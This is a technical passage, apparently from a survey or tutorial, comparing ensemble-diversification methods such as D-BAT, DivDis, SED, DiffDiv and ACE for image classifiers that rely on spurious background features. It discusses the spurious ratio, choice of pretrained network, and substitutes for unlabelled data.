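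Suppose the first predictor is the background classifier and the second is the animal classifier, which is always right. They agree on a share r of the inputs. If cows and camels are equally common, and r is the same for both, the mutual information between the two predictors is

$$I(r)=r\ln(2r)+(1-r)\ln\big(2(1-r)\big)$$

| r | Share of familiar pairings | Agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
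| 0 | none | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | a quarter | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | half | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | three quarters | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | all | 1 | 0.69 |

The D-BAT loss is lowest when agreement is zero, so it favours the animal classifier at r = 0. The DivDis loss is lowest when mutual information is zero, so it favours the animal classifier at r = 0.5. At r = 0.25, both losses favour some other predictor.

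When r is above 0.5, both losses conflict with the training labels. At r = 0.75, for example, only a quarter of the photographs show unfamiliar pairings. A predictor that disagrees with the background classifier on half of the set must therefore mislabel a quarter of the set, made up of photographs like those in training. Unlabelled data from ordinary use may well have r above 0.5, because most cows still stand on grass.

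The value 0.5 corresponds to random pairing only when there are two classes. With q equally common classes, a spurious predictor unrelated to the true labels matches them on 1/q of the inputs. For the 65 classes of Office-Home this is about 1.5%, so a randomly paired set would be close to the r = 0 that suits D-BAT.

### A proof for straight boundaries

Benoit and colleagues prove the pattern for the quadrant task, where the true boundary is vertical. They assume the first predictor has learned the horizontal boundary and allow the second predictor's boundary to be any straight line through the centre. They raise r from 0 to 0.5 by adding points from the training quadrants to the unlabelled set. Their Proposition 1 gives the second boundary for D-BAT and for DivDis-Seq, the sequential version of DivDis.

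| r | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vertical (correct) | Diagonal |
| 0.5 | Horizontal, with the two classes swapped | Vertical (correct) |

At r = 0, the diagonal cuts each unfamiliar quadrant in half, which gives DivDis-Seq the 50% disagreement it needs. As r rises, its boundary turns towards the vertical, at an angle to the horizontal of

$$\beta(r)=90^\circ-\arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r}$$

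At r = 0.25 the angle is about 56°. If points were spread evenly over the square, the line would mislabel 25% of them at r = 0, 17% at r = 0.25 and none at r = 0.5. The method therefore loses accuracy gradually as the ratio moves away from 0.5.

D-BAT's solution at r = 0.5 is stranger because it gets every training label wrong. The paper's main text describes D-BAT as choosing among predictors that fit the training data and disagree with the first predictor on the whole unlabelled set. No such predictor exists when half of that set lies in the training quadrants, so the proof in the appendix compares the two losses instead. If predicted probabilities can only be 0 or 1, any agreement makes the agreement loss infinite. The paper concludes from this that reversing all of the first predictor's predictions gives the lowest total loss, whatever the training loss and the weight α.

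This conclusion requires a training loss that stays finite, such as a count of errors. With the usual cross-entropy, a predictor that is certain of a wrong label for a training example also has an infinite loss, so the comparison favours neither predictor. With intermediate probabilities, the outcome depends on α, the weight on disagreement, as in the colour-and-shape example. The D-BAT half of the proposition is therefore best read as describing what happens when α is large.

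Experiments with 500 training points and 5,000 unlabelled ones matched the proposition. The proof implies that D-BAT's boundary jumps to the reversed solution as soon as r exceeds 0, but in the experiments it turned gradually. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a small neural network, D-BAT misclassified some training data at r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, while DivDis-Seq did not. They give no proof for the original DivDis, but in their experiments it found the vertical boundary only at r = 0.5.

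### Images with a controlled ratio

Benoit and colleagues used dominoes that pair a digit with a vehicle, which make r easy to set. They paired zeros with cars and ones with trucks in a share r of the unlabelled pictures, and reversed the pairing in the rest. With a small convolutional network, D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other ratios. Near r = 1, both methods scored at chance, because almost no unlabelled picture reversed the pairing. Dominoes with clothing in place of vehicles gave the same pattern.

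Changing α didn't solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues first used large weights (5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis) to see what each loss does at full strength. They then used labelled pictures with random pairings to pick the best weight for every ratio, and found the same preferences. Larger weights generally gave higher accuracy, even though in the proof a large weight makes D-BAT fail at r = 0.5. Perhaps the second network stops using the digit only under strong pressure, which then conflicts with the labels of familiar pictures. D-BAT can still work at r = 0.5, as Pagliardini and colleagues showed when they reached 73.3% accuracy on these dominoes with randomly paired unlabelled pictures.

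The effect was much smaller on CelebA's photographs of faces. In this version of the dataset, the label is hair colour, which is completely correlated with gender in the training data. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

D-BAT lost 1.8 points when it used DivDis-Seq's best ratio instead of its own, and DivDis-Seq lost 1.3 points when it used D-BAT's. The two methods were level at r = 0. The large drop came at r = 1, where the unlabelled set contained no unfamiliar pairings. Average accuracy can hide bigger changes in the smaller groups, but on this evidence, including unfamiliar pairings matters more than choosing the exact share that suits the loss.

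The size of the unlabelled set probably matters too. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares methods on three benchmarks that combine spurious correlations with very few unlabelled inputs from the target domain. Most of the existing methods did poorly, and some did worse than ERM, though these were not diversification methods. Some of them train the network to represent the two domains similarly, which can match backgrounds instead of animals, and others train on the network's own predictions for the unlabelled inputs. Their failures show that an unlabelled sample from the right domain doesn't guarantee an improvement.

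### Why diversity alone guarantees nothing

Even with an ideal ratio, the losses constrain only how often predictors agree. For example, suppose two unlabelled photographs both show cows. If 1 means "cow" and 0 means "camel", the true labelling is (1, 1). Three predictors could answer (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first two disagree on both photographs, and each agrees with the third on one. Every pair therefore agrees on at most half of the photographs, yet the three accuracies are 50%, 50% and 0%.

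Benoit and colleagues generalise this in Proposition 2. For N unlabelled inputs and two classes, there can be 2N − 1 predictors such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is more than 50% accurate. With 128 photographs, that means 255 predictors.

The proof uses a Hadamard code, a collection of 2N strings of N zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Each string represents one predictor's answers. Flipping the positions where one string differs from the true labelling turns that string into the true labelling. Flipping the same positions in all the other strings preserves the differences between strings, so every other string differs from the true labelling in at least half of its positions. Removing the true labelling leaves 2N − 1 predictors.

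The proposition is stated for any N, but its construction needs a Hadamard code of length N, which exists for every power of two. The claim is false for N = 3, because it requires five labellings that agree pairwise on at most half of the inputs, and there can be at most four. This hardly affects the argument. Benoit and colleagues also prove a similar result for q classes when q is prime and N is a power of q, with 1/q in place of one half.

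The proposition shows that such useless sets exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Still, the loss doesn't favour the intended predictor, so training is likely to find it only if the network learns it more easily than the alternatives.

Benoit and colleagues measured this tendency with an agreement score. They labelled a dataset with a predictor's answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different starting weights, and counted how often the two networks agreed on further inputs. A high score means the labelling is easy for that kind of network to learn consistently. The table shows the scores for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

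| Labelling | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels outside the training data | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3% |

All the diversified predictors scored at least as high as the true labels, so the diversity losses did not lead the networks to arbitrary answers. But without pretraining, those easily learned answers were mostly wrong for the minority groups. Many labellings are easy for a ResNet-50 to learn, and pretraining made it much more likely that one of the predictors would base its answers on the bird.

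### The network and its pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Eight of the ten networks were pretrained on the ImageNet-1k photographs. SwAV, SimCLRv2, MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are pretraining methods that don't use labels. "Robust" pretraining uses labels and trains the network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to its input.

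The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC (WB) and average accuracy on Office-Home (OH), in percent. The ERM figures are for D-BAT's first predictor, and the D-BAT figures are for its second. The DivDis figures are for the better of two heads.

| Network and pretraining | WB, ERM | WB, D-BAT | WB, DivDis | OH, ERM | OH, D-BAT | OH, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
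| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
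| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

The best network beat the second best by 10 to 21 points, depending on the dataset and method. ResNet-50 pretrained with labels was best on Waterbirds-CC for both methods, and ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted how well a network would do. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was never the best here. The DINO network ranked third on ImageNet but reached only 10 to 11% with DivDis.

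On Office-Home, ERM alone varied as much across networks as the diversification methods did, with a gap of 14.7 points between its best and second-best networks, so most of the sensitivity to the network has little to do with diversification. D-BAT improved on ERM by more than four points for only one network, and DivDis did worse than ERM for seven of the ten. On Waterbirds-CC, diversification gave large gains, and ERM accuracy did not predict their size. With MAE pretraining, D-BAT's second predictor scored 43.6 points more than the first. With MoCo-v2, which had the best ERM score, the difference was only half a point.

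Some of these differences may come from tuning. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis with one learning rate throughout and chose its diversity weight from three values. The DINO network reached 55.5% on Office-Home with ordinary training but only 10.3% with DivDis. Its features clearly contained useful information, so the low score looks more like failed training than an unsuitable architecture. The 70.5% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC is also lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's usual random changes to the training images and used a different copy of the dataset to make the comparison with D-BAT fair.

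The ranking may not hold for networks pretrained on much larger collections of images and text. More recent work on pretrained networks and on diversity is only indirectly relevant. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ERM with methods that try to extract every useful feature from the training data, and identifies feature diversity as the main reason those methods do better on shifted data. This supports the aim of diversification, but it concerns diverse features rather than predictors that disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* keeps a pretrained network frozen and trains only the heads to disagree, which keeps training compute low even when the network is large. However, it is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than classify them correctly.

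### How the unlabelled data can reverse the choice of network

The best network can also change with the unlabelled set. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the group as the true label. They also used two other labellings of the same images. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, learns one of them more easily than the true labels. ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learns the other more easily.

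The training set contained about 12,000 images on which all three labellings agree, so each network trained on them in the ordinary way tends to learn the spurious labelling that suits it. Benoit and colleagues then ran D-BAT with two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images.

| r for the MLP's labelling | r for ResNet18's labelling | Accuracy with MLP | Accuracy with ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 89.2% | 56.7% |
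| 0.5 | 0 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Both rows used the same training data and differed only in the unlabelled images. Each network did well when r was 0 for the labelling its first predictor had learned, and was close to chance when r was 0.5. (One sentence of the paper swaps the names of the two unlabelled sets, but its results table and appendix both support the version here.) The spurious ratio therefore depends on both the unlabelled set and the spurious feature the first predictor uses, which can differ between networks.

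A vision transformer paired with ResNet18 showed the same reversal, but less sharply. The transformer scored 76.4% against ResNet18's 58.1% on one unlabelled set, and 68.1% against 79.0% on the other. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed the composition of the unlabelled data from one set to the other for the MLP and ResNet18, the advantage also shifted gradually between the two networks.

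They built these datasets with full knowledge of what each network learns easily, as an attacker would, so reversals in ordinary data are likely to be smaller. The test images also came from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. At r = 0 with two classes, any answer that disagrees with the spurious labelling is correct. The 89.2% therefore shows that the second MLP learned to disagree on new images, but not that it learned to recognise the ten kinds of object. Benoit and colleagues ran this experiment only with D-BAT, and expect DivDis to show a similar dependence.

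### Two predictors or many

Benoit and colleagues tested whether training more predictors can make up for a poor choice of network. They trained up to five predictors using the second-best network for each dataset and method. For D-BAT, the table shows the accuracy of each new predictor. For DivDis, it shows the accuracy of the best head for each number of heads. The Waterbirds-CC figures are again worst-group accuracy, in percent.

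| Dataset and method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

No setting gained more than 2.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs. The paper's main table reports the best predictor found so far, so D-BAT's score on Waterbirds-CC stays at 57.1% for every set size. The separate figures show that the later predictors were about 12 points worse than the second.

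The form of D-BAT's loss may explain that drop. Suppose the first two predictors are certain and disagree about a photograph, and let p be the third predictor's probability for "waterbird". Its agreement losses with the other two are −log(1 − p) and −log p. Their average is lowest at p = 0.5, so the loss makes the third predictor uncertain instead of making it use a new feature. Where the first two agree, the loss favours the opposite answer, which is wrong whenever they are right. Office-Home has 65 classes, so a third predictor can disagree with both of the others even when they disagree with each other, and there it was no worse than the second.

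DivDis has a different problem with large sets of heads. On Waterbirds-CC, its best head became less accurate as the number of heads grew towards 64. Based on a preliminary analysis, Benoit and colleagues suggest that the loss is hard to minimise with more than about eight heads because it is averaged over all pairs of heads, and that using the worst pair instead might help.

These results seem to contradict the collage experiments of Teney and colleagues in 2021, where the average of the best scores rose from 73.7% with 8 predictors to 78.5% with 96. But the predictors must together learn all four features of the collages to score well, whereas Waterbirds-CC was built around two, the bird and the background, so a second predictor may already use the one that the first ignores.

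The gradient penalty also needs more predictors to find the same number of features, because it doesn't stop several predictors from using the same block of the collage. Teney and colleagues observed that even in large collections of predictors, more relied on the digit and the clothing than on the other two blocks. The on-manifold penalty they added in 2022 reduced the number of predictors needed.

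Teney and colleagues gained almost nothing from using more predictors on photographs. On the activity-recognition dataset BAR, the best of 8 predictors scored 66.8% and the best of 64 scored 67.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Extra predictors help when the data contain several separate features that earlier predictors missed, but there is little evidence so far that they help on ordinary photographs.

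There is no rule for finding the right number of predictors in advance. Teney and colleagues warn that with too few, a single predictor may mix the intended feature with spurious ones, and with too many, several may each learn only part of the intended feature. They do not guarantee that a collection of any size contains a robust predictor. Two is a sensible starting point for D-BAT and DivDis. Someone who knows of several likely shortcuts, such as the background, the lighting and the camera, has a reason to try more.

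### What to decide first

The choice of network comes first, because the value of r depends on what the network's first predictor learns. A practitioner can train a few pretrained networks in the ordinary way and measure r separately for each one. This takes only a small labelled sample. Since r is the first predictor's accuracy on the unlabelled distribution, one can draw m inputs at random from the unlabelled set, label them, and count the number k that the predictor gets right:

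$$\hat r=\frac{k}{m},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{m}}$$

If a network classifies 8 of 16 photographs correctly, the estimate of r is 0.5, with a 95% margin of about 0.25 either way. This rules out a ratio near 0 or 1 but can't distinguish 0.5 from 0.3. With 100 labels, the margin is about 0.10. The same labelled photographs can be used to test every candidate network. The sample must be random, because photographs chosen for being unusual would make r look too low.

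Each class is worth counting separately. If half of the unlabelled photographs are cows on sand and half are camels on sand, the background classifier predicts "camel" every time, getting every camel right and every cow wrong, and r is 0.5. But the set contains only one of the two unfamiliar pairings, cows on sand, so the calculations for balanced data do not apply.

With two classes, a ratio near 0 favours D-BAT and a ratio near 0.5 favours DivDis. For values in between, Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to the estimate, which they did not test, or collecting unlabelled data with a more suitable ratio. Some later methods are designed for sets whose ratio is unknown. Calculating r doesn't show which network to keep, and ERM accuracy did not predict the gains on Waterbirds-CC, so the practitioner still has to train a pair of predictors with each promising network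 and compare the results on labelled examples from the shifted domain.

A ratio near 1 is worth investigating before diversifying. If the first predictor gets 95 of 100 photographs right, it may already recognise the animals, or the unlabelled set may contain almost no unfamiliar pairings. Testing it on a few labelled photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass can distinguish the two cases. If it gets those right, diversification can add little. If it gets them wrong, collecting more photographs of that kind is more useful than adjusting α or adding predictors.

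Methods that estimate accuracy without labels are a less certain way to find r. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores them by how well they rank networks, but choosing a diversity loss requires the accuracy itself. The methods' reliability also depended on pretraining. For instance, a method based on how often networks agree with one another worked best when the networks had been pretrained with labels.

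## What to do when the unlabelled set is missing or of unknown composition

A practitioner may have no photographs beyond the training set, or may have thousands of unlabelled ones without knowing how many show cows on sand. In the second case, it is hard to choose between D-BAT and DivDis because the best method depends on the unlabelled data, as Benoit and colleagues found. Some of the substitutes researchers have tried need only the labelled training set. Another, selective disagreement, needs real unlabelled inputs but only a rough idea of what they contain.

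### Disagreement on hard training examples

Training examples have labels, so a loss that pushed predictors to disagree on all of them would conflict with ordinary training. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, concentrate the disagreement on examples that the predictors currently get wrong. Their method, SED, gives each training example n the weight

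$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}_B^{\,2}}$$

where ℓₙ is the loss of the predictors' averaged scores on that example and ℓ̄_B is the mean of these losses over the batch. Training minimises every predictor's ordinary loss plus D-BAT's agreement loss, with the agreement on each example multiplied by αₙ.

Early in training, the mean loss might be 5, so a hard example with a loss of 10 has a weight of 10/5² = 0.4. Later, when the mean has fallen to 0.5, an example with a loss of 4 has a weight of 4/0.5² = 16, and an easy one with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. Squaring the mean keeps the weights low until the predictors are accurate enough for their errors to identify hard examples.

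SED also reduces the number of comparisons. Five predictors form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225, but SED compares only one random pair in each batch. The predictors share a frozen vision transformer, and each trains its own copy of the last two layers. With five predictors, a pass through the training data took 53 seconds, against 585 seconds when SED compared every pair. In the same timings by Rubinstein and colleagues, a pass with 50 predictors and one pair per batch took 2,189 seconds, 41 times as long as with five. This contradicts their description of the computation needed for training as constant in the number of predictors.

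The predictors were trained on the 1.28 million labelled photographs of ImageNet and tested on several shifted sets. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them, and ImageNet-R shows familiar objects as drawings, cartoons and other renditions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the predictors' averaged scores.

| Method | Pairs compared per batch | Ordinary images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Strongest corruption |
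|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | none | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 38.5 |
| D-BAT loss on outside images, 5 predictors | all | 85.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 40.3 |
| SED, 5 predictors | one | 85.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 40.6 |
| SED, 5 predictors | all | 85.1 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 40.2 |
| SED, 50 predictors | one | 83.7 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 39.4 |

SED with one random pair of predictors per batch beat the D-BAT loss by 4.6 points on ImageNet-A and 2.9 on ImageNet-R, even though D-BAT's unlabelled images came from one of those test sets. But the advantage disappeared when SED compared every pair, so the gain seems to come mostly from the random pairing rather than the hard examples. Rubinstein and colleagues introduced random pairing to save time, but noticed that it sometimes made predictors differ even without a diversity loss. Running the D-BAT loss on outside images with random pairs would test this explanation.

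SED's gain also depended on the network and on how the predictors were used. Ordinary networks with varied training settings did at least as well as SED when only the best of five predictors was used for each test set. With a frozen ResNet18 in place of the transformer, SED and ordinary networks both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R.

The evidence for using hard examples is stronger on Waterbirds, where every version compared all pairs. With four averaged predictors, worst-group accuracy was 80.6% for SED, 78.3% for both DivDis and D-BAT, and 72.0% for ordinary training. DivDis and D-BAT used the validation images as an unlabelled set, while SED used only the training images. DivDis still produced the best single predictor, at 87.2%, compared with 83.5% for SED.

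Waterbirds suits SED because a background predictor misclassifies the 240 training birds on the "wrong" background. These birds get high weights, and they are the inputs on which a bird predictor and a background predictor should differ. Waterbirds-CC has no such birds because the correlation between bird and background is complete. Its hard examples must be hard for some other reason, such as a bird being small or partly hidden, and disagreement on them need not involve the background.

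### Ambiguous, rare and mislabelled examples

A high loss does not show why an example is hard. If a training set contains a few cows on sand, their loss is high because the predictors rely on the background, and disagreement on them is useful. A photograph of both a cow and a camel is ambiguous, so two predictors can reasonably give different answers. But a camel mislabelled "cow" also has a high loss. The ordinary loss pushes every predictor towards the wrong label, and the agreement loss pushes some of them away from it. This might stop one predictor from memorising the error, but it cannot reveal a new feature, since nothing in the photograph supports the label. Label errors may also gain influence as training continues, because their loss stays high while the batch average falls.

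Rubinstein and colleagues argue that their predictors disagree on ambiguous images, and show the five ImageNet-R pictures that caused the most disagreement. One is a comic-style drawing labelled "cowboy hat", for which "comic book" would also be a valid answer. These are test pictures, however, so they give little evidence about the training examples with the highest weights.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for accuracy. Predictors were trained to disagree on 18,002 training images on which a pretrained network had less than 20% confidence, and to fit the labels of all the others. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 48.5%, against 48.1% with SED's changing weights, but the score for detecting strongly corrupted images was lower, at 0.845 against 0.896. Neither experiment separates ambiguous examples from mislabelled ones. Looking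 through the hundred training examples with the highest SED weights takes a few minutes and shows which kind is more common.

### Detecting unfamiliar images with SED

For detection, Rubinstein and colleagues introduce a score that rises when predictors favour different classes:

$$S(x)=\sum_{c}\max_{m}\,p^m_c(x)$$

Here p^m_c(x) is the probability that predictor m gives to class c. They also divide by the number of classes, which does not change the ranking of images. S is 1 if five predictors are all certain of the same class, and 5 if they are certain of five different classes. If two predictors give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, S is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

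The table gives the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing each kind of unfamiliar image from ordinary ImageNet images. The first two methods use the highest averaged probability as their score, and the others use S. iNaturalist and OpenImages-O contain objects outside the ImageNet classes. The last column gives the accuracy of each row's SED predictors on ordinary images.

| Unfamiliar images | Single network | Ordinary networks, varied settings | D-BAT loss | SED | Ordinary accuracy of the SED set |
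|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild corruption | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.599 | 0.681 | 1.0% |
| Strong corruption | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.894 | 1.0% |
| iNaturalist | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 82.9% |
| OpenImages-O | 0.909 | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 82.9% |

SED had the highest score in every row, but on the corrupted-image task it no longer worked as a classifier. Its five predictors gave five different answers to practically every image, including ordinary ones, so a user would need a separate network to classify the images. Detection still worked because the average S rose from 3.98 on ordinary images to 4.16 on mildly corrupted ones and 4.46 on strongly corrupted ones. For unfamiliar objects, SED lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points and scored at most 0.006 higher than the D-BAT loss.

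### Perturbed and blurred inputs

Altering training inputs is another way to get disagreement data without collecting any. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that changes a predictor's answer. In the earlier two-number example, a cow on grass is (1, 1), where the first number is the background and the second is the animal. The background predictor answers "cow" whenever the first number is positive, so moving the input to (−0.1, 1) changes its answer to "camel". A second predictor that must disagree with it on this input has to answer "cow", as the animal predictor does.

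This works because the perturbation moves the input towards a real new combination, a cow on sand. But in a photograph, the smallest change that alters a network's answer is usually faint noise that doesn't look like sand. A second network could learn to ignore that noise and still rely on the background. Small perturbations therefore have much the same weakness as input gradients, which can point towards images unlike any real photograph. They are more promising for tables of measurements, where a small change in one column has a clear meaning.

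Blurring keeps an image closer to something a camera could produce. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* chose blur after a test on five independently trained networks that classified EuroSAT satellite images. The entropy of their averaged predictions was 0.08 on clean images, 0.10 after a 90-degree rotation and 0.17 with part of the image masked. It rose to 0.65 with added noise and 0.75 with strong blur. Blur also made the networks disagree more, while leaving the scene's main colours and layout intact.

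The resulting method, the Agree–Disagree Pseudo-Ensemble, measures disagreement on the blurred images with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It computes the divergence between each head's probabilities and the average over all heads, then averages these divergences. The result is zero when the heads agree completely and at most ln 5, or about 1.61, for five heads. With a weight of 0.3, disagreement can lower the loss by at most about 0.48.

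The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in percent, for recognising images from two other aerial collections as unfamiliar. The networks were spiking transformers, which pass information between units as discrete pulses.

| Method | UCM images | AID images | Accuracy on EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 94.8 | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| Three networks with five heads each, ordinary loss | 95.1 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
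| Three networks with five heads each, disagreement on blur | 97.1 | 97.3 | 98.3 |

The last two rows have the same architecture, so the disagreement loss accounts for the gain of one to two points. The gain was under one point with a spiking ResNet. These experiments measured detection and did not test whether any head classified shifted images more accurately.

There is reason to doubt that blurring the training photographs would help, because they would still show cows on green grass and camels on yellow sand. The spurious ratio of the blurred set would stay near 1, where disagreement between the heads can only make one of them wrong. Blur could help against a shortcut that it removes, such as fine texture, but it cannot separate an animal from the colour of its background.

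### Generated images that recombine features

A generative model could supply the missing images of cows on sand. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion model on the same completely correlated images as the predictors. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new ones by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The paper's method, DiffDiv, then trains a set of predictors to fit the real labels and to disagree on 3,000 generated images.

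A perfect model of completely correlated data would never generate a new combination of features, so DiffDiv depends on the generator's errors. Scimeca and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models represented different image features separately and could combine them in new ways. A model might learn to draw several colours and shapes before it learns which colour belongs to which shape, and some of the images it generates during that period would have new pairings.

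They measured this on ColorDSprites, a set of simple shapes in which colour, orientation, size and shape all predict the training label. They used a nearly perfect classifier, trained on data with every combination of these features, to count new pairings at each stage of the generator's training. At first, many images had new pairings, but their quality was poor. For a while after that, the images looked realistic and a smaller share still had new pairings. With further training, the generator reproduced the training distribution almost exactly and new pairings became rare.

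The generator must therefore be trained for the right length of time. The useful interval was roughly 10 to 100 passes through the data for ColorDSprites, 450 to 800 for the face collection UTKFace, and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. No generator was trained for more than 1,200 passes, so the interval for CelebA may extend further. Users won't have a classifier trained on every combination, so Scimeca and colleagues suggest training predictors on images generated at several stages of the generator's training and choosing the stage that gives the most diversity for the smallest loss of ordinary accuracy.

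They trained sets of 100 networks with five diversity losses. The table covers one of these losses, which pushes each predictor's output away from the average, and shows the share of predictors that still relied on the shortcut. The last column gives the predictors' mean accuracy on data with the training correlations, first for ordinary training and then for DiffDiv.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Disagreement on real images | Disagreement on generated images | Accuracy, ordinary and DiffDiv |
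|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | Colour | 100% | 91% | 89% | 100.0%, 78.4% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 100% | 62% | 77% | 92.0%, 81.6% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 100% | 86% | 92% | 85.7%, 65.9% |

The real images in this comparison had randomly paired features. Generated images worked about as well on ColorDSprites and less well on the faces. Across all five losses, 77% to 100% of the DiffDiv predictors still used the shortcut, so the abstract's claim that the method removes dependence on shortcuts is too strong. However, only one predictor in a set of 100 needs to use the intended feature.

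The remaining predictors may not be good enough. Scimeca and colleagues assigned each predictor to the feature on which it scored highest, so one that had become poor at everything could still count as having stopped using the shortcut. Accuracy on the other features rose by only 3 to 8 points on ColorDSprites and by 0.5 to 2 points on CelebA. Generated images can at least be checked by eye before any predictors are trained. If a few hundred of them include no cow on sand, the generator has not produced the kind of image that the disagreement loss requires.

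### Disagreeing on only part of the unlabelled set

If real unlabelled inputs are available but their composition is unknown, the predictors can be trained to disagree on a small part of the set and allowed to agree on the rest. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe the composition by its mix rate. For two features, this is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the features give different answers, or one minus the spurious ratio. ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate.

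ACE trains two heads on a shared network, and both fit the training labels. At each step it also looks for the unlabelled inputs on which the heads are most likely to disagree. Suppose the heads have just begun to separate and give these probabilities:

| Unlabelled photograph | Head 1, probability of cow | Head 2, probability of cow | Head 1 says cow, head 2 camel | Head 1 says camel, head 2 cow |
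|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Cow on sand | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Camel on grass | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.095 |

Both heads still classify by background, but head 2 is less certain when the animal and the background conflict. The last two columns multiply the heads' probabilities. With a lower bound of 0.5, ACE selects two of the four photographs, the one with the highest value in each of these columns. These are the camel on grass and the cow on sand. ACE then trains head 1 to predict "cow" for the camel on grass and "camel" for the cow on sand, and trains head 2 to predict the reverse. This makes head 2 the animal predictor. The other two photographs contribute nothing to the loss, whereas D-BAT would also push the heads to disagree on them.

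Let p₁ and p₂ be the heads' probabilities for cow, T₁ the k photographs with the highest values in the fourth column, and T₂ the k with the highest values in the fifth. The loss on the unlabelled set is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_1}\big[-\log p_1(x)-\log(1-p_2(x))\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_2}\big[-\log(1-p_1(x))-\log p_2(x)\big]$$

ACE chooses T₁ and T₂ again for every batch. It also raises the bound gradually from zero, so at first the heads disagree only on the clearest cases.

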